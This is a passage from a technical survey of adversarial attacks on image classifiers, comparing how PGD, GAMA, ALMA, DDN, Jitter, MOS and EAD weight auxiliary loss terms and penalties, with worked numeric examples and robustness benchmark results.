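The compromise has a lower total than the strong perturbation only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower total than the invisible one only if λ is below 2/3. No λ satisfies both conditions, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects the compromise. It is still on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one goal means worsening another, because neither alternative is better on both goals. If the compromise had scored 0.4 on each goal, minimizing the sum would have selected it for any λ between 2/3 and 1.5.

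Optimisation researchers call points like the compromise "unsupported", meaning that they lie on the worse side of a straight line between other attainable points (*ParetoChat*, 2026). If all points between the two ends of the front are unsupported, a weighted sum reaches only the ends (*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, 2024). Someone who sweeps λ then sees the result jump from one end to the other, and could easily conclude that no compromise exists.

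A cap does find the compromise. If visibility may not exceed 0.7, the strong perturbation is ruled out, and the compromise has the lower attack cost of the remaining two. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) give the general theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, a study of structural design. Every point on the front is the solution when the cap equals that point's own value. They also note that a cap can be so tight that nothing satisfies it or so loose that it changes nothing, and that the range in between is usually unknown beforehand.

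A penalty can have the same effect if it applies only to the excess over the limit. If max(visibility − 0.7, 0) replaces visibility in the sum, the totals become 0.3λ for the strong perturbation, 1 for the invisible one and 0.6 for the compromise, which has the lowest total for every λ above 2. The Carlini–Wagner hinge works this way, since it adds nothing to the loss once the attack has succeeded. Ramirez and colleagues criticize sums of the raw quantities but exempt penalties of this kind.

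This makes it more plausible than the cosine example suggests that the penalised and constrained problems are equivalent for some c, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* claims. But the equivalence concerns exact minima, and gradient descent on a network may stop elsewhere.

### Schedules and normalised gradients

The simplest alternative to a fixed weight is a schedule. In the sign-step example, suppose λ falls linearly from 1 to 0 over ten steps. A coordinate with a threshold of 0.5 then follows the penalty for the first half of the attack and the attack loss for the second. The final steps maximise A alone, starting from the point reached with the term's help. This suits a term meant to guide the search, and the guided attack of Sriramanan and colleagues reduces the weight of its term in this way. It does not suit a term that describes how the finished perturbation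 should look, because the last steps can undo its effect.

When only the final result has to meet a condition, the weight of the term enforcing it should rise during the attack. *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation* (2022) uses a rising weight to create training images. The method changes an image so that a network's internal features move as far as possible, while a hinge term penalises any large loss of confidence in the correct label. The hinge's weight λ grows exponentially to 10 over five steps, passing through about 1.6, 2.5, 4.0 and 6.3, while the step size shrinks. The attack can therefore explore images that break the condition in early steps and be pulled back towards meeting it in later ones. A schedule still needs a starting value, an end value and a rate, so it replaces one number with three. It also depends on the step number and not on the state of the attack,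 so the weight increases as much for an image that meets the condition at once as for one that never does.

Scaling g and r to equal length before adding them deals with differences in units, but it also discards the information in their lengths. For the squared-length penalty, r is δ itself, so the pull towards the original image grows with the perturbation and at some size balances the attack loss. After normalisation, the pull has the same strength at every size. If g keeps its direction and the attack takes plain steps, a relative weight below 1 lets δ grow until it reaches the budget, a weight above 1 shrinks it to almost nothing, and no weight produces a size in between.

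Rony and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the penalty. Their attack, called DDN for "decoupled direction and norm", normalises only the gradient of the attack loss and controls the size of the perturbation separately. Each step goes as follows:

1. Scale the gradient to a fixed length and add it to δ.
2. If the current image already fools the model, multiply the permitted length by 1 − γ, and otherwise by 1 + γ.
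3. Rescale δ to exactly that length and clip the pixels to the valid range.

The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation. Near the model's decision boundary, the length alternates between too short and just long enough. Each increase and decrease together multiply the length by 1 − γ², so it slowly shrinks. DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in less than 10 minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours and produced larger perturbations. DDN relies on the fact that rescaling a vector to a given length is trivial, whereas adjusting it to a given level of visual similarity, for example, is not.

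### Multipliers updated during the attack

A more general method lets the attack adjust the weight in response to its own progress. Where a condition has the form h(δ) ≤ 0, the attack gives it a multiplier μ and alternates between two updates. It takes a step on δ with μ as the weight, then changes μ by

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\, h(\delta)\big)$$

The weight rises while the attack violates the condition and falls when the attack satisfies it by a margin. The step size η sets how fast the weight changes, and Ramirez and colleagues note that setting η = 0 recovers the fixed penalty.

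In the one-coordinate example, the condition is 1 − 2δ ≤ 0. For a given μ, δ² + μ(1 − 2δ) is smallest at δ = μ. If μ starts at 0, η = 0.25, and the sum is fully minimised over δ each time, the multiplier goes through 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 and approaches 0.5, halving the remaining distance with each update. This limit is also the target of the binary search over c.

Simple multiplier updates can oscillate or fail on harder problems. On their cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer only with a more elaborate update that damps the multiplier's swings. Augmented Lagrangian methods, the standard remedy in optimisation, add a term that grows faster than linearly with the violation. That term would not be enough by itself. Minimising δ² plus (ρ/2)(1 − 2δ)² gives δ = ρ/(1 + 2ρ), which is 0.33 for ρ = 1 and 0.4975 for ρ = 100, but does not reach the required 0.5 for any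 finite ρ. Adding the multiplier term with μ = 0.5 puts the minimum at exactly 0.5 whatever ρ is. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) write in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* that the multipliers make ever-growing penalties unnecessary, and that the squared terms guide the search while the multipliers are still poor estimates. Their attack gives each condition its own multiplier and ρ, which makes sense for conditions as different as a debt-to-income ratio and the model's decision.

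Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, brought the method to attacks on image classifiers. Their attack, ALMA, minimises a distance D from the original image subject to d < 0, where d is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. They divide the lead by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits so that rescaling all logits has no effect. A penalty function P(d, ρ, μ) joins the condition to the distance. At every step ALMA does the following:

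1. Run the model and compute d.
2. Take the slope of P with respect to d as a new estimate of the multiplier. The estimate is above μ if the attack has not yet succeeded and below it if it has.
3. Move μ part of the way towards the estimate.
4. Take a gradient step on D + P and clip the pixels to the valid range.
5. On every tenth step, multiply ρ by 1.2 if no step has succeeded so far and d has fallen by less than 5% since the last check.

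Both μ and ρ start at 1. The slope of the chosen P is then 2.125 if d is 0.5 and 0.44 if d is −0.5. In a 1,000-step attack, the first update moves μ a tenth of the way from 1 to that slope, which gives 1.11 or 0.94.

A textbook augmented Lagrangian method finishes minimising over δ before each change of μ. Rony and colleagues found that too slow for attacks of a few hundred steps, so they update δ and μ together. This made the attack unstable, because μ kept spiking and the distance spiked with it. Step 3 fixes this, and in a run on one MNIST digit it reduced the final perturbation's length from 2.13 to 1.71.

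The table gives median distances, averaged over three models per dataset, for ALMA at 1,000 steps and for Carlini–Wagner attacks with nine search rounds of up to 1,000 steps each. In two of the comparisons, the Carlini–Wagner objective uses a different distance, either CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference, or LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of images.

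| Distance | Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Model runs per image | ALMA (1,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 7,976 | 0.38 |
| Length | ImageNet | 0.57 | 7,248 | 0.35 |
| CIEDE2000 | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 6,729 | 0.78 |
| CIEDE2000 | ImageNet | 1.39 | 5,635 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS | CIFAR-10 | 0.0047 | 6,658 | 0.0060 |
| LPIPS | ImageNet | 0.0207 | 4,950 | 0.0113 |

ALMA found smaller perturbations in five of the six comparisons, with a fifth of the computation or less. According to the paper's text, the penalty attack has equal or better LPIPS results on both datasets, but the figures show that only for CIFAR-10. It is hard to tell how much of ALMA's advantage is due to the multipliers, because it also has a different attack loss, a different optimiser and a step size fitted to each distance. The experiment on a single digit is the only direct test of how ALMA updates the weight.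 ALMA also has settings to choose, though Rony and colleagues kept nearly all of them the same across datasets and models.

Methods with multipliers are commonly called "primal-dual", but the name does not guarantee an adaptive weight. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps λ fixed and uses the dual variable only to handle a penalty without a smooth gradient.

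### Objectives with several terms

Each additional term brings another weight, and the number of combinations to search multiplies. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined shows what can happen when an evaluation skips this work. The defence applies two separate checks to each input, and its developers had tested it with a loss of the form

$$L = \lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

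where L₁ is a cross-entropy loss and the other terms represent the checks. There is one weight for four terms, so nothing adjusts the last three relative to one another. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that any optimiser would minimise all four at once. They suspected that L₁ would dominate and that the other terms would leave the final adversarial example unchanged. Balancing even two terms, they write, is often difficult and requires adaptive tuning of λ.

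A much simpler attack replaced the four-term loss. It reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the defence detected none of the adversarial inputs.

It is difficult to say how much harm the weighting did, because the original loss was not the only fault and Tramèr and colleagues did not report a run of the same loss with better weights. They found that the developers' version of PGD neither took the sign of the gradient nor normalised it, so the tiny cross-entropy gradients of a confident model produced tiny steps. At one budget, plain PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time on cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time on a logit-based loss, whereas the usual difference is a few percentage points.

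Tramèr and colleagues advise against unnecessary terms because when an attack with only one term fails, there are few possible causes to check. The developers used four terms and one weight, so they could not easily tell whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the terms were badly balanced.

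## Terms that help the search find a misclassification

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because an image that survives the attack may still have an adversarial example within the budget. The auxiliary terms in this section are meant to lower that bound. Since they only guide the search, the attack can drop them before it ends.

### How PGD misses an error

The wrong class with the highest logit at the start is not always the one the attack can reach. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) gives an example using a linear classifier with two input values. The logits are 0.105 for the correct class, −0.442 for class 2 and −0.488 for class 3. An attack that increases the margin, meaning the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, therefore moves toward class 2. But the logits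 change at different rates, and the boundary with class 3 is closer, at a distance of 0.50 compared with 0.72 for class 2.

Suppose the length of δ may not exceed 0.6. The margin attack goes to the edge of the allowed disc in the direction of class 2 and stays there, because class 2 remains the runner-up and the gradient never changes. The cross-entropy gradient includes every wrong class, and with steps of twice the cap it reaches class 3 on the second step. (The paper sets the cap at 0.4, but with the numbers it prints, no perturbation that short changes the label.)

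Gradients can also be uninformative. A very confident model has tiny cross-entropy gradients, and some models have a loss surface so uneven that the gradient at one point does little to predict the gradient at the next. Sriramanan and colleagues plotted such a surface for a model trained on FGSM examples.

Random restarts and a separate targeted run for each wrong class both help with these two problems, but they multiply the computation. For targeted runs, the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes.

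### The guided attack

Sriramanan and colleagues try to get a similar benefit from a single run. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) uses the margin between probabilities as its attack loss and adds a reward for changing the model's output. With p_k for the probability of class k, it maximises

$$\max_{j\neq y} p_j(x+\delta) - p_y(x+\delta) + \lambda \sum_k \big(p_k(x+\delta) - p_k(x)\big)^2$$

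The clean probabilities p_k(x) do not depend on δ, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the added term as

$$2\lambda \sum_k \big(p_k(x+\delta) - p_k(x)\big)\, \nabla_\delta\, p_k(x+\delta)$$

The gradient of the squared-change term is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class probabilities. Each weight is 2λ times the change in that class's probability so far. Suppose the probabilities have moved from (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.80, 0.08, 0.12), and the first class is correct. With λ = 1, the weights are −0.20, +0.02 and +0.18. The next step therefore lowers the first class further and favours the third, which has gained most. Sriramanan and colleagues compare the effect to momentum.

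In this case the margin also gives the third class the most weight, since that class is already the runner-up and the margin's weights are −1, 0 and +1. The auxiliary term makes more difference if the outputs have only reached (0.85, 0.08, 0.07). The second class is then still the runner-up, so the margin's weights are −1, +1 and 0. At λ = 50, the attack's usual starting value, the auxiliary term adds −5, +1 and +4. The totals are −6, +2 and +4, so the third class gets twice the weight of the second.

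The term has no gradient at the clean image, so GAMA starts from a noisy image. It adds noise of ±ε to every pixel value, which puts the start further from the clean image than uniform or Gaussian noise would. According to Sriramanan and colleagues, this makes the early gradients more reliable. But the noise can also raise the probability of the correct class. If that probability rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the term at λ = 50 gives the correct class a weight of +2, which outweighs the margin's −1, and the attack would begin by making the model more confident. The algorithm as printed avoids this because its first step follows the margin alone.

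The weight λ falls linearly from 50 to 0 over the first 25 of 100 steps. The decay is necessary because the term rewards any large change in the outputs, whether or not it causes an error. For example, with the clean outputs above and λ = 50, the objective is higher for (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), which is correctly classified, than for (0.48, 0.49, 0.03), which is misclassified (18.69 versus 17.65).

Experiments on a ResNet-18 that Sriramanan and colleagues trained with their own defence confirm that the schedule matters. Without the term, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 48.40%. Decaying λ to zero over 25 steps lowered this to 47.76%, but decaying it over all 100 steps raised it to 50.64%, making the attack weaker than it was without the term. The defence penalises the same squared distance during training, which may exaggerate the effect.

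### The term's share of the gain

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Sriramanan and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on PGD examples using Mądry and colleagues' method. Robust accuracy was 53.49% under 100-step PGD and 50.04% under GAMA-PGD. The closest competitor, FAB, reached 50.67% but took about six times as long. FAB treats the decision boundaries as flat and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses one. GAMA-PGD also beat every earlier untargeted attack on the other nine defences tested.

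Plain PGD differs from GAMA-PGD in its attack loss and its starting noise as well as in the term. The supplementary material adds these changes one at a time, on a network trained with the TRADES defence and a budget of 0.031:

| Attack, 100 steps | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 55.61% | |
| Margin between logits instead | 54.19% | −1.42 |
| Margin between probabilities instead | 53.94% | −0.25 |
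| Squared-distance term added | 53.73% | −0.21 |
| Full GAMA-PGD, with ±ε starting noise | 53.29% | −0.44 |

The term accounts for 0.21 of the 2.32 points, or 21 of the 10,000 test images. Most of the gain comes from replacing cross-entropy with a margin. Some of the 0.44 points attributed to the noise may come from the term, since the table has no row for noise without it. With only ten steps and a constant λ, adding the term made the result slightly worse, changing the figure from 54.87% to 54.96%.

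Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, explain why it matters whether the margin is computed from logits or probabilities. The logit margin equals log p_max − log p_y, where p_max is the highest probability among the wrong classes and p_y is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient combines the gradients of a targeted and an untargeted cross-entropy loss with equal weight. The probability margin instead weights the targeted part by p_max and the untargeted part by p_y. If the outputs are (0.80, 0.08, 0.12) and the first class is correct, the targeted part has weight 0.12 and the untargeted part 0.80, so the attack still explores several classes. As p_max approaches p_y, the weights become equal and the attack concentrates on the most probable wrong class.

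### Alternating between losses

Antoniou and colleagues suggest instead that GAMA may succeed because it switches from one loss to another. While λ is near 50, the margin has almost no influence, so GAMA in effect optimises the two losses in turn. Their own attack has no auxiliary term. It maximises cross-entropy for the first half of the steps and then, starting from the perturbation already found, a margin loss for the second half. This is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weight jumps from one loss to the other halfway through.

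They tested it on 25 models, always with 100 steps. One version switches from cross-entropy to the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. On average, this version lowered robust accuracy by 1.39 points more on CIFAR-10 and 2.29 points more on ImageNet than the better of its two losses did alone. Switching between the logit margin and DLR barely helped, presumably because the two are so similar. On all 15 CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy worked better as the first loss than as the second.

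The experiments also compare ways of using cross-entropy and the logit margin within the same 100 steps. On the ResNet-50 from the GAMA experiments, cross-entropy alone gave 52.24% and the margin alone 52.59%. The better of two fixed weighted sums gave 51.59%, two separate runs of 50 steps gave 50.75%, and alternation gave 50.29%. These last three ranked in the same order on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. Alternation uses each loss in full and keeps the progress made with the first, whereas a fixed sum has to compromise between the losses at every step.

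An attack that alternates among all three losses, using GAMA's step sizes, gave a lower figure than GAMA-PGD on 11 of the 15 models and the same figure on two. Its figure was 1.10 points lower on one model, and the two attacks differed by at most 0.20 points on the rest. Alternation can therefore match GAMA without the squared-distance term, which makes the switching explanation plausible, though Antoniou and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further experiments.

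Xie and colleagues also use two stages. For the first 25 of 100 steps, their attack either raises the runner-up class's probability or lowers the correct class's probability. For the remaining steps, it optimizes the margin between the two probabilities. They report that the attack outperformed other individual attacks on leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers.

### Adding noise to the outputs

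Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, approach the problem of the wrong class from the other side. When they attacked robust CIFAR-10 models, most errors fell into a few pairs, such as cat and dog or car and truck. An attack that keeps trying the same classes may miss others within reach. Their loss, Jitter, therefore changes the relative importance of the classes at random:

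$$\Big\| \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\alpha z}{\|z\|_\infty}\Big) - Y + n \Big\|_2$$

Here z is the vector of logits, and Y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Dividing by the largest absolute logit and multiplying by α = 10 keeps the softmax from saturating or becoming nearly uniform. The attack draws new noise n at every step.

The gradient resembles that of GAMA's term, but it depends on how the outputs differ from the correct label instead of from the clean outputs. For rescaled outputs of (0.80, 0.08, 0.12), the class weights are proportional to −0.20, +0.08 and +0.12, which favours the third class. Noise of +0.1 on the second class raises its weight to 0.18, the largest of the three for that step.

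Once the model misclassifies an image, Jitter divides the loss by the length of the perturbation δ, so the attack also searches for a shorter one. The attack replaces its stored result only if the new one also succeeds, so the success rate cannot fall. Jitter's perturbations had an average length of 0.19 across 19 models, compared with 0.52 for cross-entropy. Strictly speaking, Jitter has no auxiliary term, because it replaces the attack loss and includes the length of δ as a divisor with no separate weight.

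Jitter beat cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR on all 19 models, using 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, for each loss. The median lead over the second-best loss was 0.52 points. The largest was 13.8 points, on a model with unusually small logits. Schwinn and colleagues added Jitter's components one at a time on that model. Rescaling the logits reduced robust accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%, then replacing cross-entropy with the distance reduced it to 18.13%, and finally adding the noise reduced it to 7.54%. The rescaling lowered accuracy about three times as much as the noise did.

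They chose the noise level for each model from five values, using 100 images, which added about 1% to the running time. Even with 1,000 model evaluations, DLR was weaker on every model than Jitter with 100 steps. GAMA may be stronger than either. On the ResNet-50 above, Jitter reduced accuracy to 51.08% and GAMA-PGD to 50.04%, although these figures come from separate papers with different step rules.

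### Eight losses and a few perturbations

The MOS attack, which Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MOS-Attack*, uses all its losses at every step and removes the need to choose their weights. It optimises K perturbations of the same image together. For each loss, it takes the highest value that any of the K perturbations achieves, and then tries to raise the lowest of these:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\; \min_i\; \max_k\; f_i(\delta_k)$$

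where fᵢ is the i-th loss. One perturbation can thus specialise in some losses while another takes care of the rest. The minimum and maximum have kinks that can make the search oscillate, so the attack maximises a smooth approximation:

$$-\mu \log \sum_i \Big(\sum_k e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}\Big)^{-1}$$

In an example with two losses and two perturbations, the first loss is 3 on the first perturbation and 1 on the second, and the second loss is 0 and 2. The best values are 3 and 2, so the exact objective is the smaller one, 2. The smooth version with μ = 1 is 1.81. The current loss values determine the weights in its gradient, which are 64% on the second loss at the second perturbation, 24% on the first loss at the first perturbation, and 12% on the other two combinations together.

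Treating the eight losses equally makes sense only if their scales are comparable, and they are not. While the model still classifies the input correctly, the logit margin and DLR losses are negative and the other six are positive, so the minimum is one of those two.

The eight losses are cross-entropy, the logit margin, DLR, a boosted cross-entropy that also penalises a high probability on the most likely wrong class, and four formulas that earlier researchers found by automated search. Guo and colleagues ran MOS for 50 steps on 17 models from RobustBench. With K = 1, it had a higher success rate on all 17 than a conjugate-gradient attack on the logit margin, which used five restarts of 100 steps. With K = 5, it beat the combined best results of eight APGD runs, one per loss, on 10 of the 17, but the two differed by at most 0.2 points on any model.

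To estimate how much MOS could still improve, they ran each of the eight losses separately with five restarts and kept the best of the 40 results for each CIFAR-10 image. MOS with a single perturbation came within 0.8 points of this combined result on every model.

They also examined which losses rise together by listing, for each important perturbation, the losses on which it reached at least 75% of the highest normalised value. On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of these perturbations reached this threshold on all eight losses, and on ImageNet 57.8% did. When a perturbation reached it on only some of the losses, those were most often either the first two searched losses or the other six. This overlap means that the losses seldom conflict, but it does not prove that optimising one loss helps another.

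From these groups Guo and colleagues built a smaller attack with three of the searched losses, at least one from each group. They compared it with a version that uses cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR. The table gives success rates, with cross-entropy alone for reference:

| Model | Cross-entropy alone | Three standard losses, K = 1 | Three searched losses, K = 1 | All eight, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
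| CIFAR-10, Gowal 2021 | 31.43% | 31.19% | 33.51% | 33.51% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal 2020 | 31.89% | 31.63% | 33.91% | 33.92% |
| CIFAR-10, Rebuffi 2021 | 30.45% | 30.23% | 33.03% | 33.10% |
| ImageNet, Salman 2020 | 59.02% | 58.82% | 60.86% | 61.14% |

An attack with three searched losses and one perturbation does nearly as well as the full attack. But combining the three standard losses did slightly worse than cross-entropy alone on every model, even though alternating among the same losses helped Antoniou and colleagues. Using more losses therefore does not help by itself. In the separate runs, one of the searched losses always had the highest success rate, so much of MOS's lead over cross-entropy probably comes from better losses rather than from combining them.

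### Equal cost and current standards

The number of steps is a fair measure of computation for GAMA, Jitter and alternation, but each MOS step takes about K times as much. Guo and colleagues argue that five perturbations should still take less computation than eight separate runs. They give a complexity analysis but no running times.

The usual standard is AutoAttack, which runs two forms of APGD, FAB and Square, an attack that uses no gradients. Yu and colleagues compared its published results, from at least 4,900 steps, with several attacks limited to 100. One of these, T-MIFPE, has no auxiliary term and uses cross-entropy on logits rescaled to reduce rounding errors. A selection of their robust accuracies:

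| Dataset and defence | Cross-entropy | GAMA-PGD | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21% | 53.38% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69% | 48.07% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12% | 79.69% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 20.47% | 19.20% | 19.34% | 18.95% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 29.72% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

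GAMA mostly still beats cross-entropy when both use the same amount of compute, and on many models it is nearly as strong as AutoAttack with about a fiftieth of the steps. But the simpler T-MIFPE was stronger than GAMA on all 15 CIFAR-10 models under the per-pixel cap, usually by 0.1 to 0.2 points. GAMA was stronger on four of the five CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, which have many more classes. This fits the idea that GAMA's extra term helps the attack choose among classes.

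On the level-sets model, GAMA overestimates robust accuracy by 40 points. The logit margin gave 40.07% on the same model, so the likely cause is a saturated softmax. GAMA's term depends on the same probabilities as its attack loss, so its gradient vanishes in the same places and cannot help the search there. Under a cap on the perturbation's overall length, GAMA was between 4.6 and 8.1 points weaker than cross-entropy on all five models, though its published algorithm is designed for a per-pixel cap.

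These failures do less harm if the evaluator runs several attacks besides GAMA and counts an image as robust only when it survives all of them. Sriramanan and colleagues' results show why one attack is not enough. On a 100-class ImageNet model, a single GAMA run reduced accuracy to 32.24%, slightly lower than AutoAttack's 32.98%. On an MNIST model, however, accuracy was 87.27% under GAMA and 79.02% under AutoAttack, a gap they attribute mainly to Square, one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

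In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) question the use of AutoAttack as the standard. They point out that it does not show how far its result is from the worst case, and that users cannot adjust how much computation it uses. They build ensembles from minimum-norm attacks and count every forward and backward pass as a query. When the perturbation's overall length was capped, an ensemble using 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 defences. When the change to each pixel was capped, their ensembles did so on up to 10 of 13.

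GAMA and MOS work at a fixed budget, so they are not in this pool, and the comparison does not show whether their extra losses would improve such an ensemble. The code also needs careful checking when differences are only 0.1 or 0.2 points, since Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in attack implementations when ranking 102 attacks.

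## Penalties on the size, sparsity and smoothness of a perturbation

Many auxiliary terms measure properties of the finished perturbation, whereas GAMA's term only guides the search. The simplest depend on δ alone and penalise how large the changes are, how many pixels they affect or how abruptly they vary between neighbouring pixels.

### What each penalty favours

Take a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels and a perturbation that brightens one corner by four levels:

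$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 0 & 0\\ 4 & 4 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a perturbation δ brightens each pixel in one 2 × 2 corner of a 4 × 4 image by 4, its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 16. Its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is √(4 · 4²) = 8, and its L∞ norm, the largest absolute change, is 4. A group penalty divides the image into blocks, such as the four 2 × 2 quarters, and adds up the L2 norms of the changes in each block. Only one quarter changes, so the penalty is 8. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours in δ. Four pairs cross the edge of the bright corner, each with a difference of 4, so the total variation is 16.

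The table compares this grid with three other perturbations of the same length.

| Perturbation | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Groups | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright corner (above) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 in each of the grid's four corners | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 everywhere | 16 | 32 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 8 in one corner pixel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

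An L1 penalty favours changing a single pixel, and an L∞ penalty favours brightening the whole image evenly. Both have the same value whether four changed pixels form a compact patch or are scattered across the image, but the group penalty and total variation differ between the two cases. Total variation is zero for a uniform shift of any size, so it needs a cap on the perturbation's size or a second penalty term.

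These preferences come from the penalties' gradients. The gradient of a squared L2 penalty shrinks as the change to a pixel shrinks, so few pixels return exactly to their original values. The gradient of an L1 penalty has the same magnitude for every nonzero change, so it removes small changes and leaves large ones in place. A group penalty does the same to whole blocks of pixels.

### Why add a penalty inside a budget

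A budget of four levels per pixel allows both the bright corner and any pattern that moves all sixteen pixels by four levels. The optimization selects between them using only the attack loss, so it will make a visible change even if it improves that loss only slightly.

Suppose the gradient of the attack loss A is 1 at the four corner pixels and 0.01 at the other twelve. Sign steps change all sixteen pixels by the limit of four levels. To first order, the corner pixels together raise A by 16 and the other twelve raise it by 0.48. With an L1 penalty of weight 0.05, changing one of those twelve pixels by one level would raise A by only 0.01 and the penalty by 0.05, so their perturbation stays at zero. The penalty therefore reduces the increase in A by about 3% and the number of changed pixels from sixteen to four.

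### Proximal steps

Most of these penalties are not differentiable at the very points toward which they are meant to push the perturbation. Suppose a gradient step on the attack loss has changed three pixels by (5, 3, 1), and a gradient step of size 3 on the penalty follows. With the L1 norm, this step subtracts 3 from each entry and gives (2, 0, −2), so the third entry overshoots zero. With the L∞ norm, it subtracts 3 from only the largest entry and gives (2, 3, 1), so the second entry is now the largest.

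A proximal step avoids the overshoot. It takes the result v of the gradient step and solves a small problem exactly:

$$\mathrm{prox}_{\mu R}(v) = \arg\min_{\delta}\; R(\delta) + \frac{1}{2\mu}\|\delta - v\|_2^2$$

The answer balances a low penalty against staying close to v, and μ is the penalty's weight times the step size. Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, list formulas for the common cases. For v = (5, 3, 1) and μ = 3 they work out as follows:

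| Penalty | What the step does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Reduces every change by μ, stopping at zero | (2, 0, 0) |
| L2 (not squared) | Shortens the whole vector by μ | (2.46, 1.48, 0.49) |
| L∞ | Lowers the largest changes to a common level, removing μ in total | (2.5, 2.5, 1) |
| Number of changed pixels | Deletes every change up to √(2μ), here 2.45 | (5, 3, 0) |

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, yet its proximal step is trivial. This makes it usable as a penalty after all.

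The attack by Pooladian and colleagues starts from a noisy image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. A logarithmic term grows without limit as the image nears the decision boundary, and if a step still crosses the boundary, the attack backs up. On CIFAR-10 the attack changed a median of 39 pixels, while the best working competitor changed 80. On ImageNet the step for the number of changed pixels was too strict, so they used the L1 step instead. An attack can use an exact step and still be weak. With the L∞ norm on ImageNet, this one fooled the undefended model on 33.8% of images at 8/255, compared with 98.6% for PGD.

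Total variation has no one-line formula, so they used a standard numerical routine for it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, many of the resulting images differed from the originals by a slight colour tint, as the zero in the table above would suggest. Otherwise the changes sat in a few small regions. (Attacks on printed patches use total variation too, for a different reason.)

### EAD

The elastic-net attack, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced, adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

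$$\min_{\delta}\; c\, f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here f is the hinge on logits, c comes from the same binary search as before, and setting β = 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the two smooth terms. It then resets every pixel within β of its original value to that value, and moves every other pixel β closer to its original value. The attack returns the successful image whose perturbation has the smallest combined penalty or, under an alternative rule, the smallest L1 norm.

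With β = 0.001, both attacks reached every target on ImageNet. EAD reduced the average L1 norm from 232 to 69, but increased the L2 norm from 0.71 to 1.56 and the largest change to a pixel value from 0.03 to 0.24, or from about 8 brightness levels to 61. The tradeoff was much smaller on MNIST, where the L1 norm fell from 22.5 to 17.4 and the L2 norm hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues also tried to minimise the same formula with the Carlini–Wagner change of variables and the Adam optimiser. With this method, raising β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST barely changed the L1 norm (from 22.5 to 22.3), whereas with EAD it fell from 22.6 to 13.6. They attribute this to the difficulty of following gradients across points where the formula isn't differentiable.

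At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. A proximal step should shrink each entry of the perturbation by β times the step size, but EAD's printed update shrinks it by β itself. The step size starts at 0.01 and decreases, so the L1 norm in effect counts at least a hundred times as much as the formula implies. The reported averages are consistent with this. At β = 0.01, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² is about 4.3 for the change of variables and 5.9 for EAD, so the change of variables, which seemed to fail, came closer to minimising the stated objective. EAD does produce sparse perturbations, but its β is not comparable with the β of another implementation.

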